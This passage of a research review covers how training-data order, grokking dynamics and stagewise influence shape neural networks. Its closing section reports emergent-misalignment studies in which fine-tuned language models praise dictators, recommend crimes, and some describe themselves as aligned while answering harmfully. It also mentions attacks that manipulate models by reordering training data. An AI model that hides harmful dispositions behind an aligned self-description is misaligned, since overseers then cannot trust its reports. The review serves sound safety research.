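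The orders had little effect on most of the grammar they tested. A statistical model fitted to measurements of the weights of the smallest networks also found the same sequence of training stages under all four orders, though the time spent in each stage differed. The clearest differences concerned a few constructions. Sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on one type of "who" and "what" question by about 9 points on average. Sorting by word frequency, rare words first, lowered accuracy on superlative quantifiers, phrases such as "at least" and "at most", by about 14 points. That average hides a great deal of variation:

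| Model size (weights) | Random order | Rare words first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 61.9% | 35.5% | −26.4 |
| 31 million | 63.1% | 62.6% | −0.5 |
| 70 million | 75.5% | 43.8% | −31.7 |
| 160 million | 95.3% | 80.5% | −14.8 |
| 410 million | 85.6% | 89.1% | +3.5 |

In the test, a model has to pick the grammatical sentence from a pair, so guessing would score 50%. Two of the models trained on rare words first scored below 50%, which suggests that they had learned to prefer the wrong form.

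It is hard to judge how much of this is due to order, because the random condition used a single shuffle and Elgaar and Amiri singled out the constructions with the largest differences. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* reports three ordinary training runs that differed only in their seeds. Their accuracy on quantifiers ranged from 72.4% to 79.3%, even after averaging over several checkpoints. Drops of 26 and 32 points are too large to dismiss as this kind of noise, but the smaller differences could easily be chance.

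Sorting the text by its words also sorts it by source. The frequency order put much of the computer code early, medical abstracts near the middle and general web pages late. Elgaar and Amiri therefore describe their results as effects of ordering a mixed collection of text, not of linguistic difficulty alone.

#### Reversing the order

Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Data Efficacy for Language Model Training*, compared a sorted order with its reverse. They scored every example for its expected usefulness, using two methods. One measures how well the example's gradient agrees with a target direction. The other also accounts for how quickly the gradient shrinks during training. The researchers then trained models with 160 million weights on a billion tokens and averaged their accuracy over eight benchmarks. In the "folded" order, the program goes through the sorted data three times, taking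 every third example, so each third of training runs from low scores to high ones.

| Order | First scoring method | Second scoring method |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 36.37 | 36.37 |
| Descending (highest scores first) | 35.08 | 36.36 |
| Ascending (highest scores last) | 36.45 | 37.04 |
| Folded | 37.39 | 38.08 |

Ascending order scored higher than descending order with both methods, but most of the differences are small. Dai and colleagues report an average of 37.04 here and 37.49 elsewhere for the same ascending order and scoring method, so a difference of half a point may not be meaningful. The largest loss, from descending order with the first method, comes almost entirely from two of the eight benchmarks.

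#### Separating order from selection

Stopping early or picking the best checkpoint also makes sorted training harder to compare with shuffled training. A model trained on only the first 70% of a sorted dataset has been trained on different examples from a model trained on 70% of a shuffled one, so its advantage might come from the examples left out rather than from the order.

In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained models with half a billion weights on 10 billion tokens sorted by measures such as length, readability and variety of vocabulary. Most of the sorted runs outperformed the shuffled baseline early on, but the gap then narrowed. In three settings, performance peaked before the end of training. For each of these, Zhang and colleagues shuffled the data used before the peak and trained a new model on only that data.

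The new models beat the baseline, so leaving out the hardest text helped. They still did worse than the models that saw the same data in sorted order, so the order also had an effect. The comparison slightly favours the sorted models, because Zhang and colleagues set the cut-off where those models happened to do best.

### Whether order effects are only recency

A sceptic could attribute these results to recency, arguing that a model is shaped most by what it saw last and that a sorted dataset ends on unusual material. If so, the effects should disappear after a final phase of shuffled data or enough further training, and an auditor could largely ignore order.

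Some of the evidence fits this view. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, training worked better when it ended on the highest-scoring examples than when it ended on the lowest-scoring ones. But reversing the order also changed which examples came first, so the experiment cannot show whether the beginning or the end mattered. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on text sorted by perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is to a language model, did worse late in training, when they reached the most surprising and often noisiest text.

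The drop on superlative quantifiers might have the same cause. Elgaar and Amiri suggest that it began early, because the code and templates at the start of the frequency order crowded out natural sentences. But the last blocks in that order included long runs of repeated letters, and a model that has just trained on those may have temporarily lost some of its grammar. A short final phase of training on shuffled text would help decide between the two explanations, but Elgaar and Amiri did not include one.

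Order effects can also fade as the amount of data grows. When Dai and colleagues used the folded order with their second scoring method, its advantage over random shuffling fell from 1.71 points at 1 billion tokens to 1.38 at 10 billion and 0.83 at 50 billion. LeDoux cites an earlier study by Wu and colleagues, who ran thousands of ordering experiments and found only marginal benefits on clean data when training continued to convergence.

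#### Early effects that survive

Zhang and colleagues provide the best test of the recency objection. They trained one model on 10 billion tokens sorted from less to more varied vocabulary and another on the same tokens shuffled, then trained both on the same 10 billion new tokens in random order. By the end, both models had seen the same data, but the one that began with sorted data still did 2.6% better.

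The advantage rose to 3.5% when the second phase started from the best checkpoint of the sorted run, but that model had skipped some of the harder text. The longest version of the experiment, which reached 100 billion tokens with an advantage of about 3.1%, has the same problem. A model with 3 billion weights provides a cleaner comparison because it continued from the end of its sorted phase. It finished 2.0% ahead after training on 20 billion sorted tokens and then 20 billion shuffled ones.

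Zhang and colleagues also kept the step size constant, so the shuffled phase could still overwrite the effects of earlier training. They repeated several other experiments with new seeds, but not these, so the evidence for persistence consists of single runs that point in the same direction at several model sizes.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale* followed an early effect for longer. Its models, which had 3 billion weights, first trained on brackets for only 500 steps. This raised benchmark scores in all three seeds but had no consistent effect on grammar. An extra 500 steps on ordinary text made little difference, so the gain did not come simply from longer training.

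The researchers extended two of the comparisons to 100 billion tokens, by which point the brackets, seen only at the start, made up about 1% of training. The advantage was 1.6 points on one collection of text and 1.2 on the other, no smaller than at 21 billion tokens. Models that began instead by learning to remove duplicates from lists still scored 7.2 points lower on average in the second half of their 21-billion-token runs.

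This experiment adds data at the start rather than reordering it, and Lee and colleagues' comparison of code-first and web-first training also changed the data itself. Isolating the effect of order would require training other models with the same brackets at the end or scattered throughout. The result does show that recency is not a general rule, because a brief early phase can still matter after training on a hundred times as much other data.

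In small models, order effects can even grow with longer training. Elgaar and Amiri found that the orders they tested gave similar results up to 60 billion tokens. By 300 billion, models with up to 160 million weights trained on randomly ordered data had begun to get worse, and a few directions had come to dominate their output layers. Models trained on sorted data largely avoided this. Reversing the verb-variety order for the 31-million-weight model removed most of the accuracy advantage, but its output layer was still less dominated by a few directions than under random order. At 410 million weights the differences had nearly disappeared, so the problem probably arises when a model is too small for the amount of data.

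Recency therefore explains part of the effect of order, and perhaps most of the difference between ascending and descending sequences, but not the effects that persist after a long shuffled phase. The distinction matters for attribution because early effects are the hardest to estimate, as Deng and colleagues' replay tests showed. The ordering experiments establish that early order can have lasting effects. But because they measure the combined effect of billions of tokens on average benchmark scores, they do not show which examples were responsible, or whether any of them changed how a model handles unfamiliar cases.

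### Traces of the order in the finished weights

If order has lasting effects, the finished weights might contain a record of it that another method could recover. LeDoux found such a record in a small network trained on arithmetic modulo 9,973, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The training set contained 0.3% of the possible problems. LeDoux trained the network with four orders, using the same problems equally often in each.

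The network reached 99.5% accuracy on new problems after 487 and 659 passes with two orders that stayed the same on every pass. LeDoux designed one to help and picked the other at random. When the program reshuffled the problems on every pass, accuracy was 0.30% after 5,000 passes. A fourth order, with a strong but unhelpful structure, prevented learning altogether.

The networks that succeeded represented numbers as combinations of waves. LeDoux reports that the structure of the training order determined their main frequency, which was the same with every seed. Someone who knew what to look for could therefore learn something about the order from the finished weights, even though no single training problem contained that information. The influence function does not use this information, because it reduces the weights to gradients and an average curvature.

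LeDoux also estimates that the order-dependent part of the gradient makes up about 85% of its total size over each pass. The figure was similar for all four orders, including the two with which the network learned almost nothing, so it does not measure how much order contributed to learning.

This result may not carry over to language models, which usually see most of their text only once and so have no repeated order to build up a pattern like this. But it does show that order can determine whether a network learns a rule at all. LeDoux also cites work by Shumailov and colleagues, who degraded and manipulated models by reordering their training data without changing any examples. Inspecting the examples would not reveal such an attack, just as it could not distinguish LeDoux's successful runs from the failed ones.

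## Small models studied step by step: grokking and other learning stages

Modular addition is the standard task for studying grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has fitted its training data. Grokking is a useful test of path dependence because the network seems to learn one method early and replace it with a better one late. If the replacement is complete, the early part of training should not affect the finished model. The networks are also small enough for researchers to save every step and work out how the finished model gets its answers.

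### From memorising to generalising

In modular addition, as in LeDoux's arithmetic task, numbers wrap around at a fixed value, the modulus. A modulus of 113 gives 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. In *ExPLAIND*, Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on some of these pairs and tested it on the rest. By about step 800 it answered nearly all the training pairs correctly, but its accuracy on the test pairs was still close to zero. By step 1,939 it answered all the test pairs correctly too.

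Networks that have grokked typically represent the numbers as points on circles. With modulus p, the number a becomes the point (cos(2πka/p), sin(2πka/p)), where the frequency k determines how far apart neighbouring numbers lie. Adding a number then rotates the point around the circle, and sums that differ by p land on the same point. One network normally uses several frequencies.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, explain the delay as a change in how the network learns. While its weights are still close to their starting values θ₀, its output is approximately

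f(θ) ≈ f(θ₀) + ∇f(θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(θ₀) differs from input to input but does not change during training, so it acts as a fixed set of features (quantities computed from the input). Training only adjusts how much each feature counts. This "lazy" learning can fit the training pairs, but the random starting features are poorly suited to modular addition, so the model does not generalise. With more training, the weights move far enough to change the features.

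Kumar and colleagues tested this by multiplying the network's output by a constant. When the constant is large, small changes to the weights change the output a lot, so the network can fit its training data before its features have changed much. As the theory predicts, larger constants lengthened the delay and small ones removed it. The delay also required a training set of intermediate size, because the network doesn't generalise with too little data and generalises immediately with a lot.

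Earlier explanations of grokking relied on weight decay, but Kumar and colleagues observed grokking without it, in a network whose weights grew. Weight decay still mattered in Tian's (2025) *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, where two-layer networks grokked with a little weight decay and failed to grok without it. In Tian's analysis, once the output layer has fitted the data using random features, the gradient reaching the hidden layer shrinks to roughly the size of the weight decay, so without weight decay the hidden layer gets almost no signal to learn from.

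Tian also proves, for a simplified network, that each hidden unit at first learns independently and moves towards a single frequency. The possible end points are disconnected, and for an odd modulus they are all equally good. A unit's starting weights should therefore largely determine which frequency it learns. But many sets of frequencies give the same answers, so networks can differ in their weights without showing path dependence in behaviour.

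### Whether the late change erases the early path

Grokking at first appears close to the extreme that Hebbar and Hubinger call minimum path dependence, in which late training replaces early mechanisms. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for this view in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* They worked with the effective learning rate, which for common optimisers is the step size divided by the overall size of the weights. A step of a given length changes a network less if its weights are large.

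Lyle and colleagues trained transformers on a fifth of the pairs for modulus 117, keeping the size of the weights roughly constant and the step size too small for grokking. At a chosen moment they raised the step size, and later they lowered it again. Raising it to 0.001 did not lead to grokking. Raising it to 0.01 did, even after several hundred thousand steps, so the network could still move away from its first solution after a long period of memorisation.

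The training pairs stayed the same throughout, so the step size, not any particular example, caused the late change. Attribution methods that divide credit among training examples cannot identify such a cause. A high effective learning rate is not always enough to produce the change. In networks with layer normalisation, which rescales internal signals, Lyle and colleagues also had to shrink the normalisation's own scaling weights.

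Random features may be easier to replace than features learned from data, so Lyle and colleagues also tested networks that had already learned from data. They trained image classifiers on 10%, 50% or 100% of the CIFAR-10 photographs for 70 passes, then on the full set for another 70. With ordinary training, the networks that began with less data ended up less accurate. This lasting harm from early training is called primacy bias. Raising the effective learning rate at the start of the second phase removed the gap.

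Whether early training has a lasting effect can therefore depend on how training continues. However, the image experiment compared only overall accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues found that language models with similar accuracy often give different answers, so the early phase could have changed individual predictions without changing overall accuracy.

#### The same features with different encodings

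In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) compared networks that grokked with networks that generalised steadily. They used the same data and architecture for both but multiplied the starting weights by different constants. Larger starting weights make learning lazier, so the networks that had them grokked. A run counted as grokking if the delay between fitting the training data and generalising was longer than the time taken to fit the data.

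In modular addition, both the grokked networks and the others learned frequencies. On a measure of how specialised each unit is, a score of about 0.5 means that the unit responds to the sine and cosine of one frequency. The grokked networks averaged 0.43 and the others 0.53. This measure does not show whether two networks learned the same frequencies. In a second task, the networks classified simulated magnets as ordered or disordered from grids of up and down spins. In both kinds of network, every unit in the final layer tracked the magnet's energy.

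The networks differed in how efficiently they stored what they had learned. Manning-Coe and colleagues set the smallest weights to zero and measured how quickly accuracy fell. In the best case, a steadily trained network for modular addition lost 5% of its accuracy after they removed 95% of its weights. They estimated its compression at 25 times that of the original model and about five times that of a network trained through grokking.

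That figure overstates the effect of the path alone, because reaching it also required ten times as much weight decay. At that setting the frequency representation was breaking down, so the most compressed networks no longer clearly had the same features. At the normal weight decay, steady training produced more compressible networks with a batch size of 64 but not 200, and it never did so in the magnet task. In a related conference talk, *Same features, different encodings*, Manning-Coe described the work as case studies of path dependence and added handwritten digits as a third task, with efficiency differing by up to a factor of ten.

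The starting weights therefore affected something that ordinary test accuracy does not measure. The differences appeared only after pruning, much as the differences between pretrained models in Yang and Park's result appeared only after further training.

Modular addition is also a limited test of path dependence, because once two networks answer all 12,769 pairs correctly, there are no other inputs on which they could disagree. The question-forming models from Qin and colleagues, by contrast, differed on sentences whose correct form the training data did not determine. Agreement between grokked networks is therefore little evidence about tasks in which several rules fit the training data.

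### Whether different runs learn different algorithms

Two networks that give identical answers could still compute them differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported this for addition modulo 59 in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They described two algorithms that both begin by placing the numbers on a circle.

The "clock" algorithm adds the two angles, as when one counts hours around a dial. For each possible answer c, its score is

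cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

which is highest when c is the correct sum. The "pizza" algorithm averages the two points instead. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which slice of the circle contains the midpoint. Its score has an extra factor:

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The extra factor is 1 when the two numbers are equal and falls to 0 when they lie on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. A pizza network compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Zhong and colleagues found that one such network had an accuracy of 32.8% when they kept only one circle and 91.4% when they kept three.

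Which algorithm appeared depended mainly on attention, the mechanism that sets how much each part of a transformer's input affects the others. Zhong and colleagues mixed learned attention with a version that gives both numbers equal weight. Networks switched to the clock as the share of learned attention rose, and wider networks needed a larger share. These are differences in architecture, so they are not path dependence in the strict sense. Many runs fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy had clearly circular representations, and the researchers left the others for later study.

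Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, dispute that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. They took Zhong and colleagues' trained models and grouped the first-layer units after attention by frequency. They then examined the activity of each group as a single shape, whereas earlier work had looked at units one at a time. In both the clock and the pizza models, the activity formed the same flat disc, the shape that averaging two points produces.

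They also prove that if each unit adds a wave that depends on a to a wave that depends on b, the group's activity must form either this disc or a torus (the surface of a doughnut), depending on whether the two waves are aligned. Neither shape is a clock, and measurements of hundreds of trained circuits fit the theorem's assumptions. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise in ordinary training. The torus appeared in networks that receive the two numbers side by side instead of added together, so architecture still affected the geometry.

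*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a common method at a more abstract level. Each group of units narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers. In one pizza network with modulus 59, for example, a group with frequency 15 responded to numbers about four apart. Adding the groups' outputs singles out the number common to all the sets. This is an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several others.

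Zhong and colleagues did measure real differences in the outputs. The score for the correct answer depended strongly on the gap between the two numbers in their pizza example, and much less in their clock example. Whether these count as two algorithms depends on how detailed the description is. The evidence that seeds alone produce different algorithms for modular addition is therefore weak, although seeds can change the frequencies.

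### Influence that changes during training

Grokking is one case of learning in stages. When a network learns this way, a training example that helps at one stage may do harm at another, and a single influence score for the whole run would hide this. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) therefore calculates influence repeatedly during training.

They use the Bayesian influence function, which replaces the single set of weights with a probability distribution that favours weights with low loss. Let ℓᵢ and ℓⱼ be the losses on two examples. The influence of example i on example j is the rate at which the average of ℓⱼ changes as example i gets more weight in the loss:

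influence of i on j = −Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ)

The covariance is positive if parameter values that give a low loss on one example also tend to give a low loss on the other. Giving example i more weight makes parameter values with a low loss on i more probable. If those values also give a low loss on example j, the average loss on j falls. A negative influence therefore means that i helps with j. The formula does not require inverting the Hessian, so it avoids the problem that flat directions cause for classical influence functions.

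#### A worked example with two phases

Suppose the distribution covers two separate regions of weight space, U and V, with probabilities π and 1 − π. Lee, Smith and colleagues call such regions phases. The law of total covariance splits the covariance into two parts:

Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ) = [π · Covᵤ + (1 − π) · Covᵥ] + π(1 − π) · Δᵢ · Δⱼ

The part in square brackets is the average covariance within the phases. In the remaining part, Δᵢ and Δⱼ are the differences in average loss between the phases on examples i and j. This between-phase part is largest when the two phases are equally probable and close to zero when one is nearly certain.

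Take a covariance of −0.01 within each phase and loss differences of 0.4 and 0.5.

| Probability of the two phases | Within phases | Between phases | Total covariance | Influence of i on j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | −0.010 | +0.050 | +0.040 | −0.040 (helps) |
| 99% and 1% | −0.010 | +0.002 | −0.008 | +0.008 (harms) |

The influence changes sign even though nothing changes within either phase. During the transition, example i helps with j because both do better in the same phase. Once the transition is almost over, only the slight conflict between them within each phase remains. Influence can therefore peak during a transition, and the peak is largest for the examples on which the phases differ most.

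The between-phase part can also capture effects that derivatives at a single minimum miss. In the two-valley model, the extra example has a loss of 0 at w = +1 and 2 at w = −1. If the distribution is concentrated equally at these two points, the covariance between this loss and w is ¼ × (0 − 2) × (1 − (−1)) = −1. The influence on w is then +1, which correctly indicates that the example favours the right-hand valley. If the distribution covers only the valley that training reached, the influence is zero again.

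Lee, Smith and colleagues sample weights near a saved checkpoint and penalise moving away from it, so their estimate can detect alternatives near the checkpoint but not a distant basin that the run might have entered much earlier. They also acknowledge that the theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner, not the optimisers that train real networks.

#### When "dog" helps and when it harms

Lee, Smith and colleagues first tested the idea on a two-layer linear network that learns the features of eight living things. Such networks are known to learn broad distinctions before fine ones, separating first animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then individual species. While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, training on "dog" helped it learn "sparrow", because both are animals. When it began to separate mammals from birds, training on "dog" made it worse at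 "sparrow", because it also attributed dogs' features to sparrows.

Retraining without "dog" gave a similar pattern over time. The researchers displayed the sampling settings that matched retraining best, which makes the agreement less impressive. But they also derived the pattern mathematically for this network, and damped classical influence functions produced it too when calculated at many checkpoints. Much of the benefit therefore comes from measuring influence repeatedly, whichever formula is used.

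To test timing directly, they removed "dog" for windows of 100 passes through the data, starting at different points, and measured the loss on other items during each window. Removal raised the loss on "cat" most around pass 3,000 and lowered it most around pass 6,000. Both times matched extremes in the estimated influence. The critical period for "sparrow" came earlier, since the network separates mammals from birds before dogs from cats.

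These measurements cover only the window, not the end of training. The lasting effect should be small here, because the network has enough capacity to fit all eight items and would learn whatever it missed with further training. Influence can therefore vary greatly over a run even if the final behaviour isn't path-dependent. Showing path dependence would require a change in one window that still affects behaviour at the end of training.

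#### Repeated patterns in language models

Lee, Smith and colleagues studied induction in language models, which is the ability to continue a repeated pattern. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text and "A" appears again, the model predicts "B". In a public Pythia model with 14 million weights, the influence between tokens in such patterns began to strengthen around step 128 and weakened after about step 30,000. Opening and closing brackets had a positive influence on each other very early in training, but it soon became negative as the model learned to tell them apart.

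They then trained a similar model themselves and saved it every 100 steps. The influence between repeated tokens rose sharply just after the model's induction heads, the parts of the attention mechanism that carry out induction, began to form. The timing suggests a link but does not show that the repeated patterns caused the heads to form when they did.

An intervention on a transformer with 3 million parameters provides better evidence. The researchers multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four for 500 steps, varying the starting step across runs while keeping the initial parameters and data order the same. Without this intervention, induction was strongest around step 9,000. Starting the intervention at step 4,000 or 5,000 made induction appear sooner, in some cases by step 5,000. Intervening in the earliest windows delayed induction or prevented stable induction heads from forming,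 and starting at step 2,000 made little difference at first.

Extra training on a pattern can slow its learning if it comes too early. This experiment addresses the replay question more directly than an average over seeds would. But it compares single runs, and Kwok and colleagues found that almost any early disturbance can send a network into another basin. Lee, Smith and colleagues report no runs that gave extra weight to unrelated tokens, so some of the early delay could be a general effect of disturbing the run.

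Trajectory scores can also hide an example's effects, because they usually add them up over the whole run. If an example lowers a loss by 0.3 early in training and raises it by 0.3 later, its total is zero, although it may have mattered at both stages. Reporting the stages separately would avoid this.

### An exact account of one run

ExPLAIND, the method from Eichin and colleagues, keeps the stages separate and also records which weights changed. It divides a finished model's prediction into contributions from each training step, each example and each weight. The starting point is that the final prediction equals the initial one plus all the changes along the way:

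f(θ_N) = f(θ₀) + Σₛ ḡₛ · (θₛ₊₁ − θₛ)

Here N is the number of steps, and ḡₛ is the gradient of the prediction, averaged along the straight line between the weights before and after step s. Averaging makes the sum exact, whereas using the gradient at only one end would leave an error at every step. The method then splits each weight update into a part for weight decay and a part for each example, including examples from earlier batches that still affect the update through the optimiser's momentum.

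A computer has to approximate the average by evaluating the gradient at several points on the line. With 100 points per step, the sum reproduced every classification decision of three small networks. With 10 points, it matched the modular-addition transformer only 75% of the time.

#### What the account reveals about grokking

For the transformer that grokked at step 1,939, the method attributed early memorisation mainly to the output layer. The attention layer and the first of the two layers after it then became more influential. In the last phase, the input and output layers adjusted to the representation these middle layers had built, and weight decay contributed more than the training examples did.

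Cyclic patterns in the influence scores appeared around steps 450 to 500, before the network had finished memorising its training pairs. The structure behind the sudden rise in test accuracy therefore began to form much earlier than the rise itself. An auditor who looked only at the steps where accuracy rose would miss part of the explanation.

Eichin and colleagues tested this account by transplanting layers. They copied the attention layer and the next layer from the fully trained network into a new network with otherwise random weights. The new network generalised within 200 training steps and skipped the memorisation phase. Transplanting the attention layer alone also worked, and layers taken from step 1,539 worked almost as well. In the reverse experiment, putting the outer layers from the fully trained network into earlier checkpoints improved accuracy, while other combinations reduced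 it.

The transplants are good causal evidence that the middle layers are enough to make generalisation fast. They do not identify the examples that produced those layers, or show what would have happened without some of them.

The researchers also applied the method to EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion weights. Until about step 60,000, most of the improvement came through the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately. After that, attention layers contributed more. The researchers had only 37 checkpoints, so they simulated one training step at each, using a newly sampled batch. The sums matched the loss changes in those simulated steps very closely, but they don't exactly describe EuroLLM's actual training.

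#### Why an exact account does not predict removal

The two-valley model shows the difference between accounting for a result and predicting a different one. If we take the prediction to be the weight w, each contribution is a change in w.

| Contribution to the final w | Run with the extra example | Run without it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | −0.010 | −0.010 |
| Extra example | +0.101 | 0 |
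| All steps on the main loss | +0.909 | −0.990 |
| Final w | +1.000 | −1.000 |

The account of the first run is exact, and it attributes 0.101 of the movement in w, a tenth of the total, to the extra example. Without that example, w would have ended at −1, not at the roughly 0.9 that subtracting 0.101 gives. The main loss contributed +0.909 only because the extra example had already moved w across the hilltop, so removing the example changes the other entries as well.

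The same problem affects ordinary networks that never come near such a divide, because each example's contribution depends on the weights that earlier examples produced. ExPLAIND also treats AdamW's recorded step scaling as fixed, which is correct for describing the run but not for predicting how training would go without a particular example.

Eichin and colleagues state that their method is "not designed to provide causal explanations", but they tested how well its data scores predict the results of retraining. On a small image task with half the data removed, their method had a linear datamodeling score of 0.06, compared with 0.05 for each of the attribution methods TracIn and TRAK. They note that this test concerns the average training run, whereas their scores describe a specific one. But the two-valley example shows that an exact account can also fail for the specific run. Predicting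 what that run would have done without a given training example requires recalculating the later steps from the weights it would then have had.

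## Language-model experiments on where misaligned behaviour comes from

Large language models have too many weights and training steps for anyone to explain completely how they learned to behave badly, so researchers often study cases whose immediate cause they already know. In emergent misalignment, for example, a developer fine-tunes a well-behaved model on harmful examples from one narrow field, and the model then misbehaves in fields the examples didn't cover.

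Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by training models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. They gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared.

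The fine-tuning data is clearly part of the cause, but it does not explain why a model applies what it learned more broadly, or why only some models do. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight models with public weights and found that their susceptibility ranged across almost the whole scale it used, and that Qwen3.8-27B showed practically no change. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models.

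Most of these studies use a second language model to score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

### Whether the route through fine-tuning matters

If fine-tuning can end in several basins, a model in one of them might give bad advice only in the field it was fine-tuned on. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for such a basin in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice using different step-size schedules. The step size fell smoothly in some runs, and restarted or rose and fell in cycles in others. They then searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better-behaved answers than the other.

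The researchers found only small differences, which shrank as they evaluated more answers, as would be expected if the differences were noise. Across most of their models and datasets, misalignment increased as training loss fell, so how much a model learned from the bad advice seems to matter more than the path its training took.

This is evidence against path dependence during fine-tuning, but only for one model and one dataset. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues accept that the runs may have reached the same minimum, or different minima that all produce misalignment. Every run also began from the same finished model. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks are far more stable than randomly initialised ones, so pretraining could already have determined the outcome.

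When training stops matters more than the schedule. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models mastered the narrow task before they became misaligned, and stopping training early usually prevented the misalignment while keeping over 90% of task performance. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) looked for an internal change marking the onset of misalignment but found none that recurred reliably, so there may be no single event for an attribution method to find.

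The order of two fine-tuning datasets can also change the result. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a model on harmful advice and on 600 examples in which the assistant claims to be conscious. When the consciousness examples came second, the model gave fewer harmful answers and rated itself as less misaligned. When they came first, the model rated itself as more misaligned, but its rate of harmful answers hardly changed. Recency may explain part of this, since 600 examples in which the assistant denies being conscious reduced harmful answers by a similar amount when they came last.

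### What the model brings to fine-tuning

A misaligned model misbehaves much more on some questions than on others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues explained 20 to 50% of the variation in alignment scores using the model's internal activity on each question before fine-tuning on harmful data.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found a simpler predictor, which was how far a question lay from the average fine-tuning prompt in the original model's internal activity. After fine-tuning, closer questions tended to draw more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Fine-tuning taught the harmful behaviour, but how far it spread depended on representations the model already had.

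Nadaf tried to isolate the part of the model responsible for misaligned behaviour. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct identical responses after two introductions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. The differences in the model's internal activity defined a small set of directions, a "persona subspace", which was similar across four unrelated fields. Nadaf extracted this subspace before any harmful fine-tuning.

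Removing the persona subspace from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% (pooled over three seeds) to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers without any fine-tuning. A subspace that existed before fine-tuning is therefore enough to produce the behaviour, and the behaviour did not form without it.

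The removal also eliminated the narrow bad behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach, so it may have taken away the model's ability to portray any bad character. Nadaf used a model that had already been through pretraining and alignment training, so the experiment does not show which of the two created the subspace.

#### The first step and the finished model

Nadaf also calculated whether the first step of fine-tuning would make misaligned answers more likely, using essentially the first-order score from the retraining tests. On 69% of question groups, insecure code pushed harder towards misalignment than the same code presented as educational. The calculation also predicted how far fine-tuning would shift the model's preferences on each question group, with a correlation of nearly 0.8. The relationship was almost the same at step 20 as at step 375.

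The correlation is weak evidence for local explanations, because most of it reflects how easily each question's answer moves under any fine-tuning. Ordinary chat data scored higher than insecure code, and insecure code with its prompts and answers scrambled scored higher still. An auditor who ranked datasets by this score would blame the wrong dataset. The total weight changes of three models that did become misaligned pointed towards misalignment five to seven times less strongly than the first training step on insecure code.

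After training, the models given insecure code produced 1.8 to 5.2% misaligned answers and those given the educational version produced 4.5 to 8.0%, so the answers did not show the expected difference either. The first-step difference was real, but it did not predict which dataset would produce the more misaligned model.

### Harmful models that describe themselves as aligned

If fine-tuning simply switched on a villainous character, a misaligned model should describe itself as misaligned. Weckauff and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on six harmful datasets. They showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled. They also asked each model 350 potentially harmful questions ten times each and recorded how often at least one of the ten answers was harmful.

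| Fine-tuning data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, medical and extreme-sports advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 92% |

The models in the bottom three rows also tended not to choose their own harmful answers when asked which of two responses they would have given. All six models began with the same weights, so pretraining alone did not determine how a misaligned model would describe itself. The description depended on the fine-tuning data, even between datasets that produced similar amounts of harm.

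Li, Dai and colleagues see such dependence on the data as evidence against the persona explanation. They took several fine-tuned models and extracted from each the direction in internal activity that separates misaligned from aligned answers. In one Olmo model, the directions from training on medical advice and on financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. Nadaf found close agreement between three misaligned models, but all three had trained on advice, so Li, Dai and colleagues would also expect them to agree.

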